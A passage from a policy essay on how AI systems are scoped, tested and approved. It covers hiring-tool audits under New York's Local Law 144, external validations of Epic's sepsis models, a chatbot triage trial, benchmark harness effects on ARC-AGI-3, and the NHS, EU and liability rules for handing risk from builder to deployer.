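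The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations. Both authors work for DCI, a consultancy that had produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's sample. Nobody has ruled on whether the 17 problems are violations.

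Better enforcement would catch employers who break the rules, but it would not improve audits that follow the rules and still reveal little. The law does not require anyone to state what decision the audit should inform. An applicant wants to know whether this employer's use of the tool treats people like her fairly, but a pooled ratio may show only that the tool selected groups at similar rates across several employers and jobs.

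The law also lets employers influence whether they need an audit. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors does not need an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, that figure can't show how many are breaking the law.

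### Who should write the scope

Each party to a deployment knows something that the scope needs, and each has a reason to leave something out.

| Author | Knows | May not know | Why it might narrow the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | How the model works and where it has failed | How customers use it | A clean result helps sales |
| Deployer | Its staff, workflow and the people affected | How the model works, or how to test it | It may already have paid for the tool |
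| Approver | The rules, and evidence from similar systems | Conditions at each site | A narrow scope is quicker to review |
| Independent evaluator | Test methods, and failures it has seen elsewhere | Both the model and the site, unless others give it access | It wants the client to hire it again |

The builder's conflict of interest is the best documented. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet launch dates. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

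An outside audit doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the builder still sets its scope. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit and controlled its scope, according to *Outsider Oversight*. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame the questions its auditors asked. *Outsider Oversight* concludes that an audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit when the company selects and pays the auditor and determines the scope and access. Most evaluators of the largest AI models get only the access that ordinary users have and depend on the companies' goodwill for more, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

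The strongest evidence on paying auditors comes from a two-year field experiment at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012). Some plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a random sample of their readings. Auditors under the usual system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

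The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It concerned a legal limit that neither the plants nor their auditors could alter. In Gujarat a friendly auditor had to misreport a number, whereas in an AI evaluation a friendly auditor may only have to accept a convenient scope and can then report every number truthfully. New York's rule bars auditors who have a job with, or a financial stake in, the employer or the supplier, but it does not stop either from choosing the auditor.

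Approvers have less to gain from a flattering result, and a regulator can require the same scope from every builder. But a regulator may lack the technical staff to keep up with new models, which is one reason *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors under public supervision. A regulator also cannot know how every ward is staffed. The scope it sets will therefore tend to be a minimum that deployers have to add to.

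The deployer should write the first half of the scope, up to the list of possible harms, because those steps depend on facts that only the deployer has. The builder should supply the configuration and its record of known failures, but should not be able to remove harms from the list. Ideally, an evaluator chosen by neither of them would select the test population and calculate the sample size. Whoever will accept the residual risk should sign the scope and the pass mark before testing starts, so that they commit to both before anyone knows whether the tool will pass.

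Deployers have conflicts of interest too. A hospital manager who has spent a year's budget on a warning tool will be reluctant to define a test that it might fail, so somebody else at the hospital should sign off on the test. NIST's rule that a system's owner cannot authorise it follows the same reasoning. Many deployers are also small, and a small hospital may have no statistician. A group of hospitals could share one, pool their ward records and write a common scope for general wards, with blanks for each hospital's staffing and rate of deterioration. They should publish each hospital's results alongside the total, because a pooled figure could hide a ward where the tool fails.

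## How much results change between test and use

Even a well-scoped test predicts performance only to the extent that real use resembles the test. Results can change because the system is used with different people and data, because people interact with it in ways the test left out, or because an organisation runs it in a different configuration. Researchers have measured all of these gaps and found some large and others negligible, so an approver cannot correct for them by subtracting a standard amount from every test result.

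### Different people and data

More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic had tested the model at three sites and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

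In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, by 27,697 adults, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They were 7% of the cases, which is probably the best measure of what the model added to ordinary care.

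The hospital paused the alerts before the study came out. It did so in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for predicting sepsis that staff have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal health agencies' and removed scores that came after a clinician intervened. Singh objected that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients,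 though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

The Michigan study therefore changed both the hospital and the definition, so it cannot show how much of the drop each caused. But the low result was not unique to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies of the model and got an AUROC of 0.65. It found a much smaller gap for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, which scored 0.70 in five outside studies against the company's 0.73, although three of the five had a serious risk of bias.

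Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. It replaced a single weighted formula with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, using the scores it produced in live operation. To compare the health systems, the study set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

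| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

This time Epic's figure for the new model held up at new sites. The old model, which ran silently on the same patients for comparison, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four health systems, so in at least one of them it performed as well as Epic had originally reported. A hospital there that trusted the original figure would have been right only by luck.

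But an alert threshold chosen at one hospital did not suit another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's 14, its staff would have had many more alerts to answer. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, yet only a fifth of its flagged visits involved sepsis, because sepsis was rare among its patients.

The study cannot show how well the model works straight from the supplier, because all four systems had tuned it locally beforehand. The alerts may also have prompted staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. That would make the model look better than it is, although the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available, because the model gives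 them no reliable score. At Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total.

Each hospital chose to switch the alerts on, so each in effect approved the model itself, relying on tests that Epic had run. Any hospital with a capable data team could have run the missing test, because its records held both the scores and the outcomes. Epic could also have organised one across its customers. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally but name no rule that requires it, and they note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

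### Different human interaction

Unlike a sepsis model, which computes its score without being asked, a chatbot can only work with what people tell it, and they then have to act on its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial from Oxford, studied members of the public using a chatbot to decide what was wrong with them.

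Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned each to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. The participants named the conditions they suspected and chose a course of action. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

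| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

Most people in the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The control group was more likely than people with a chatbot to name a relevant condition, and about as likely to choose the right course of action.

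Information was lost both when people described their symptoms and when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the missing details never came up. Many people then failed to pick the right suggestion. The models also contributed by giving inconsistent advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

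Cheaper tests did not predict these results. The models mostly passed a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios from real people. Testing a chatbot on simulated users to save money could therefore miss the problems that real users have.

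The trial has limits too. The participants only imagined having symptoms, and the models date from 2024, while those of late 2026 are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will also do better. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with human participants, so its exact figures can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots.

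The gap between test and use can be much smaller, or at least people can gain a lot from a model, when they know what to tell it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. Unlike most patients, medical students have learned which symptoms matter. Doctors normally draw out this information by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which a referral letter and an interview were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients, and proposes testing whether chatbots ask the key questions before they give advice.

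OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a clinician, on 7 January 2026. It developed the service alongside its own benchmark, HealthBench, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In that outside test, which used written cases, the service recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home, as *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's format contributed to such failures. This is plausible, so the figures should be treated with caution. But even a better test format would not show how real patients fare if it still used written cases, which leave out problems such as a patient forgetting to mention a symptom.

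OpenAI built and tested the service and offered it directly to the public, so there was no hospital in between that might have tested it locally. OpenAI was therefore the obvious party to run a trial with ordinary users. Such a trial need not be expensive. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, though the researchers' time cost far more. Bean and colleagues urge developers, policymakers and regulators to treat such trials as a foundation for testing before release, but they cite no existing duty to run one.

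### Different configuration

The same model can also score differently on the same tasks when its setup changes. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup. The benchmark is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, verified both results, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

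A model needs many requests to play a long game, and the software around it (the harness) determines what carries over from one request to the next. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries over only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises a conversation that grows too long.

OpenAI had drawn attention to these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness then in use discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

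| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public puzzles, OpenAI's own test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap between the two harnesses also depends on how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for every reasoning level. At the lowest level above none, the model scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% on the adapted one. The best scores on each, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different reasoning levels, so the difference between them reflects a change in reasoning level as well as harness.

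The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts the harness with the model, but the lower score, 62.7%, also came from a harness, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the true one. OpenAI uses the adapted settings in its own products, so for people who use those products, the standard test understates what the model can do. The higher score is misleading for a company that connects the model to its own software and discards the reasoning. That company would also pay more, since GPT-6.2 Astra's standard run cost about $24,200 and its adapted run about $4,100.

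Some adaptations distort a test. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer if the tester reports the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In an earlier experiment that supports this distinction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness built by hand for one game and scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported. A deployer could expect the benefit of a general setting to carry over to its own work, but not the benefit of a harness written for the test.

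The name "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore doesn't identify the system that was tested. An adequate description would also give the reasoning level, what the model keeps between requests, what happens when its memory fills up, and which tools it can use. These details also matter outside puzzle games. Suppose a hospital approves a model for summarising long patient records, after a test in which the software condensed older text. If the hospital's own software, which nobody has tested with the model, deletes older text instead, the summary may omit an allergy that a doctor recorded on the first page.

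No regulator's permission depended on these scores, but customers use them to compare models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that does not mention the harness. ARC Prize ran both tests, and its own testing policy commits it to labelling them separately, but that policy does not bind companies that quote the results.

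A company that builds its own software around a model is the only party that can test that combination before using it. The model's developer can help by publishing the settings behind its scores, as OpenAI did in July when it recommended that customers use the same settings as its own products. If the company ignores such advice, it should be responsible for the resulting loss of performance. If the developer advertises a score without the settings, it should share responsibility when a customer expects the same result from a different setup.

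## Handing risk from builder to deployer

Deployers benefit when a builder publishes the settings behind its test scores, but to run the system safely they also need to know how it fails, which conditions the tests covered, and which precautions the builder expects them to take. In a handover of risk, the builder passes on this information and the deployer agrees to take specific precautions.

### Handovers and disclaimers

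At handover, the builder should disclose what it tested, on whom and in which configuration, which failures it knows about, and how much risk remains after its own safeguards. It should also name the transferred controls, the safeguards it relies on but the deployer must carry out. For the hospital warning tool, one of these might be that nurses keep up their normal observation rounds. The deployer then checks what the builder can't see, such as whether the hospital's patients resemble those in the tests and whether its staff have time for the transferred controls.

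*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Brown, 2023), argues that deployers need information from their suppliers to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report problems to whichever supplier can fix them.

A handover gives the deployer a task and the information needed to do it. For example, the builder of a warning tool would tell the hospital that 47% of warnings were correct in tests where 10% of patients deteriorated, that a larger share will be false where fewer patients deteriorate, and that the hospital should measure the share of correct warnings on its own records before switching the tool on. Anyone can then find out whether the hospital ran that test. A disclaimer such as "Clinicians must always use their own judgement" can look like a handover, but it shifts only the blame for a failure. It gives a nurse no idea which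 warnings to doubt, and nobody can easily show whether she used her judgement.

### Two safety cases for one system

In 2009, England's health service introduced two standards for this handover, now numbered DCB0129 and DCB0160, and it published the current versions in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems. The manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the work on risk. The manufacturer records each hazard to patients in a hazard log, with its likely causes, controls and risk rating. It then uses this evidence to argue in a clinical safety case report that the product is acceptably safe, and sends the report to every organisation that installs the product. The report must identify any controls transferred to those organisations.

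Under DCB0160, the hospital appoints its own clinical safety officer and makes a safety case for its own setting. Shahidipour explains that the hospital must look for risks that arise locally, for example from changes to workflow, staff training or connections to other systems. It has a right to ask for the manufacturer's report, and must assess and implement the transferred controls. NHS guidance is that adopters should make sure the developer complies with DCB0129 and should not adopt technology that fails the standards.

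The international standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, instead makes the manufacturer alone responsible for ensuring that risk controls are in place, according to the consultancy 8fold Governance. If the instructions rely on the customer's backup power supply, the manufacturer has to verify that this is an effective control. The manufacturer must tell customers about residual risks but need not share its risk file. A hospital that buys a warning tool as a standalone device, to which the English pair does not apply, may therefore learn which risks remain without seeing the manufacturer's reasoning.

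### One hazard in both documents

In the two-hospital example, a nurse ignores a correct warning because most of the earlier ones were false. Suppose the tool runs inside each hospital's electronic patient record, so both standards apply. The entries below are invented, and the percentages come from the earlier calculation for the two hospitals.

| | Company's log (DCB0129) | Hospital A's log (DCB0160) | Hospital B's log (DCB0160) |
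|---|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that are correct | 47% in the test records, mostly from intensive care | 47% on its own records | 7.5% on its own records |
| Controls already in place | None that the company can rely on everywhere | A nurse within sight of the bed, and continuous monitors | Observation rounds every few hours |
| New controls | Built in: the screen shows the readings behind each warning. Transferred: measure the share of correct warnings locally, train staff, review unanswered warnings monthly | All three transferred controls | All three transferred controls, plus a higher alarm threshold |
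| Likelihood of harm after controls | Low, if the hospital carries out the transferred controls | Low | High until the threshold changes |

Hospital B finds the problem before any patient comes to harm, because the company named the local measurement as a transferred control and the hospital carried it out. But the hospital may not be able to solve the problem itself. If the company sets the alarm threshold, the hospital has to ask for a change, and the company has to revise its safety case because its tests used the old threshold. A higher threshold also means more missed patients, which both logs list as a separate hazard. Hospital B's safety officer should refuse to sign until the company has dealt with both issues.

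In the opening example, the patient's family did not know who had the duty to test the tool on a general ward. Under DCB0160, that duty falls to the hospital. If the company had hidden that its records came mostly from intensive care, it would have failed in its own duty under DCB0129, and the two documents would show whether the company or the hospital had failed.

Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) notes that the standards do not define "existing controls", and that what organisations write in those columns of their hazard logs varies greatly. The accompanying guidance describes existing controls as measures already in place that will remain after the system goes live. Hospital B could therefore count its observation rounds as an existing control and rate the hazard as moderate from the start. If the ward later cuts the rounds because the tool seems to make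 them unnecessary, that rating will be wrong, and nothing in the log will show the error unless somebody reopens it.

### A stronger legal duty, not yet in use

Shahidipour calls both standards mandatory. NHS England is more precise about the law and describes a weaker duty than that. Health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which means they must take them seriously but can depart from them for a good reason.

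Parliament has since provided stronger powers. On 7 July 2025, "must comply" replaced "have regard to", and since 5 February 2026 the duty can cover IT suppliers as well as health bodies. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers, but the existing versions do not. For now, a manufacturer's duty to hand over a safety case depends a good deal on hospitals insisting on it when they buy.

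NHS England ran 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 to prepare the review of both standards. Every group wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and none thought another standard could replace the pair. That support is not surprising, since the participants were manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and industry experts, many of whom work with the standards for a living. Their criticisms are more informative. Every group found gaps in the standards' coverage of AI governance, complex interactions between systems, and hazards that cross from one organisation to another. They also wanted better monitoring after a system goes live, closer tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply.

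Weak monitoring matters most for a handover. In the example, the company transfers a control, a monthly review of unanswered warnings. That review achieves nothing if nobody outside the ward asks to see it.

### What the National Commission heard and recommended

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption, according to the minutes of the commission's second meeting.

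MHRA (2026) summarised the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence, about two-thirds of them from individuals. Depending on the group, between 77% and 88% of respondents thought the law on liability had gaps or was inadequate. Three-quarters of patients and members of the public judged existing law unfit for AI, as did about half of health professionals and half of healthcare providers. Industry respondents were less critical, with 62% saying that existing law works in most cases but leaves some uncertain, and another 14% finding it sufficient. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure opinion in the country or even in each profession.

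The commission also asked who should be liable when a patient comes to harm. Some respondents named the professional who used the tool, others the hospital that deployed it and others the manufacturer, while many wanted liability shared according to each party's role. MHRA's summary gives no percentages for these answers. The commission asked respondents to consider two scenarios, one where a professional wrongly overrides a correct tool and one where a professional follows a wrong one. Both focus on the professional and leave out whoever chose the alarm threshold.

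Under current law, the hospital usually faces the claim. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, considers patients far more likely to pursue the treating organisation than the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports a legal taskforce's view that an NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals, has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients. The trust must answer for their care even if somebody else supplies part of it, so it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. It can then try to recover the money from the developer, through an indemnity in the contract or under a 1978 law that lets one liable party claim a contribution from another.

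A patient may still end up with nobody to claim from. If the doctor reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, the hospital will argue that there was no negligence, and the claim against it may fail. The patient could then claim against the developer, but Clyde & Co doubts that software on its own counts as a product under Britain's 1987 product liability law. The firm's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the British position with the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

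MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and other health bodies each have their own responsibilities. The commission recommends that contracts between manufacturers and providers set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff are not left with all the work after a tool goes live. It also recommends that health departments give hospitals a toolkit for judging whether they are ready to deploy a product and carry out its controls. It wants manufacturers to report on performance more regularly, the MHRA to have stronger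 powers such as fines, and health bodies to work together on redress for patients who receive substandard care.

The recommendation on contracts is the most useful of these for a handover. It would make each transferred control part of a signed agreement between both sides, and it could cover standalone devices that DCB0129 and DCB0160 leave out. HTN reports that many makers of AI devices place their own products in the lowest risk class, so a hospital may have only the maker's claims to rely on for how a product behaves. A contract could at least make the maker accountable for those claims. Contracts work less well for a small clinic that has to accept a large supplier's standard terms, and NHS Resolution warns that an organisation that agrees to carry the manufacturer's risk could face additional liability.

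The commission did not settle who is liable. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the commission's concern that clinicians could become a "liability sink" but regretted that it made no specific recommendations on product liability law. Her organisation has an interest in moving liability away from doctors, but she is right that a list of responsibilities does little for a patient who cannot sue the maker of faulty software. The government has promised a formal response.

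### Instructions and duties in EU law

The EU's AI Act handles the handover of risk mainly through the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the builder of a high-risk system must tell deployers its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the requirements for input data. Under Article 14, the builder must build human oversight into the system or identify oversight measures suitable for the deployer to carry out. The second option is very close to a transferred control.

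Article 26 then legally requires the deployer to follow the instructions, provide competent oversight and manage inputs. The deployer must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the builder and the authorities and suspend use. This gives deployers in Europe a clear way to report problems to the builder, an area where the English focus groups found their own arrangements weak.

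Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm those people, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the national authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that ranks job applicants with software would therefore have to make an assessment, but most private employers would not. Article 27 does not cover a hospital warning tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

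The English approach is narrower, since it covers only harm to patients, but it gives the hospital more information. A European deployer receives the builder's conclusions, while an English hospital also receives the argument for them and must write its own. The European builder also writes the instructions that the deployer must follow. It could protect itself by requiring a doctor to confirm every output within five minutes, knowing that few wards could manage it. The word "suitable" in Article 14 should rule that out, but somebody would have to challenge the instructions first. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody knows how authorities will interpret them.

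### Who will pay for a safeguard

Suppose Hospital B could employ someone to follow up every unanswered warning, at a cost of £40,000 a year. This would cut the yearly chance of an avoidable death on its wards from 6% to 1%. If a death counts as a loss of £2 million, the safeguard prevents expected harm of 0.05 × £2 million = £100,000 a year, for a net benefit of £60,000 a year.

Now suppose the hospital bears only 30% of the harm, because some families never discover what happened, some don't claim, and others lose. The safeguard then saves the hospital £30,000 and costs it £40,000. A manager who looks only at the hospital's budget will not buy it. In general, a party pays for a safeguard only if

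its share of the harm × the harm prevented > the cost of the safeguard

so here the hospital would need to bear more than 40%.

The outcome depends on who bears the other 70%. If the company does, the safeguard saves it £70,000, so it could pay the hospital between £10,000 and £70,000 towards the cost and leave both better off. A contract that sets out each side's risk controls is a natural place for that bargain. If patients and their families bear the 70%, no such bargain is possible, because they are not party to the contract and have probably never heard of the tool. Only a rule will then get the safeguard put in place, such as a binding DCB0160 with somebody to check compliance.

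A court could also create the incentive by finding a hospital negligent for omitting a £40,000 safeguard against a £100,000 loss and making it pay for the loss in full. A hospital that expected to pay £100,000 would buy the safeguard. But this works only if claims succeed often enough. NHS hospitals also pay claims through a scheme they fund jointly, so a single hospital may bear only part of the payment. Many managers would buy the safeguard anyway because they care about patients, and the calculation shows how much the present arrangement relies on that.

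### Four ways to allocate the risk

The company could own all the risk, much as ISO 14971 makes the manufacturer ensure that every control works. A patient would know whom to pursue, and the company could fix a fault once for all its customers. If retraining the model costs £400,000 and prevents £10,000 of harm at each of 100 hospitals, no single hospital would pay for it, but a company that bears the full £1 million would. But the hospital would then bear none of the risk, so it would have no financial reason to staff its wards properly or follow up warnings. The company would have to police wards that it doesn't run, and might well refuse to sell to hospitals that it considers risky.

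Making the hospital own all the risk has the opposite effect. The hospital chose the ward, knows its patients and already has the duty of care, and if it has to pay for all the harm, it will buy the £40,000 safeguard. But it can't retrain the model, and the company has less reason to. NHS Resolution's indemnity continues even when staff use AI outside approved processes, unless there are criminal charges, so hospitals already collectively cover uses that no builder handed over to them.

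Many people who gave evidence to the commission preferred to split the risk by control. MHRA quotes an industry organisation that wanted to divide responsibility according to "who controls what across the AI lifecycle", and a health professional proposed much the same for liability. The best-known economic version of this idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. On that view, the company would bear the risk of faults in the model, and the hospital would bear the risk of problems with its own staffing.

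The split is hard to apply when both parties contribute to the harm. Hospital B's false alarms result from both the company's threshold and the hospital's choice of ward, so a patient would have to work out who controlled what before making a claim. The parties can also divide responsibility to suit themselves. For example, a company could keep control of the threshold but make the hospital responsible for its consequences.

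Joint ownership of the risk protects the patient better, because under joint and several liability an injured person can recover the whole loss from either party, and the two then settle their shares. According to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, some emerging American rules take this approach when a hospital substantially modifies or intentionally misuses a system and both sides contribute to the harm.

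The usual objection to sharing responsibility is that nobody ends up taking it, and the figures here support that. If the company, the hospital and the firm that connects the tool to the hospital's records each bear a third of the £100,000, the £40,000 safeguard is worth about £33,000 to each of them, so none will buy it alone. If two parties bear equal shares, it is worth £50,000 to each. Either would buy it if the other refused, but each would rather wait for the other to pay.

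| Who bears the £100,000 | Worth to the hospital | Worth to the company | Who buys the £40,000 safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | £0 | £100,000 | The company, if it can arrange it on a ward it doesn't run |
| Hospital | £100,000 | £0 | The hospital |
| Hospital 30%, company 70% | £30,000 | £70,000 | Neither alone on the ward, but the company gains by paying the hospital to do it |
| Hospital 30%, patients 70% | £30,000 | £0 | Nobody, without a rule |
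| Hospital, company and a third firm equally | £33,000 | £33,000 | Nobody, unless they agree to share the cost |

The objection works well against sharing a task but is much weaker against sharing liability. The company and the hospital can be jointly liable to the patient, who should not have to work out from their contract which of them is responsible, while each safeguard still has one named owner with the money and authority to carry it out. A hazard log that names an owner for every safeguard would do this, provided it includes people at the company as well as on the ward.

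## How far an approval carries when the place, the system or the use changes

An approval covers a particular version of a system, for particular uses and under particular conditions. If it relies on a hazard log for one version of a tool on one hospital's wards, it has similar limits. Sooner or later, a change falls outside those limits. Another unit wants the system, the builder retrains the model, a manager finds another use for it, or the IT department feeds its output into other software. Approvers have rules for each kind of change, but the strictness of a rule does not always match the danger of the change.

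### Reusing an approval in another place

In US defence, an official who has to authorise a system can reuse the evidence that another official collected about it. This practice, called reciprocity, avoids repeating tests, but the official reusing the evidence still has to make a separate decision.

Carroll explains that under NIST's framework, officials authorise people, processes and technology together for a specific mission, so the same software used by other people for another mission needs its own authorisation. She writes that programme managers and contractors commonly misunderstand this and treat an existing authorisation, or a place on an approved software list, as blanket permission.

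For AI systems, the Department of Defense tells the second official to check the test results, authorisation documents, acquisition records, and development process and team against the requirements of the new use. Some of this evidence carries over better than the rest. In a hypothetical case, one unit uses a model to label vehicles in drone video of desert roads, and a second unit wants to use it on a forested border in winter.

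| Evidence from the first unit | Value to the second unit |
|---|---|
| Scan of the software for known security flaws | High, if the version is the same and the scan is recent |
| Record of where the model and its training data came from | High, and it may reveal that the data contained no snow |
| Accuracy on video of desert roads | Low |
| Evidence that a trained analyst checks every label | None, unless the second unit also has such analysts |

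Reciprocity works best when both sides have agreed in advance what the first approval will count for. FedRAMP, a federal programme, assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use it. A FedRAMP authorisation counts as a defence authorisation for public information. To hold more sensitive information, a provider must adopt extra controls that the defence department has defined. A similar scale for an AI system's accuracy would be much harder to write, because nobody can list in advance every difference between places such as a forest and a desert.

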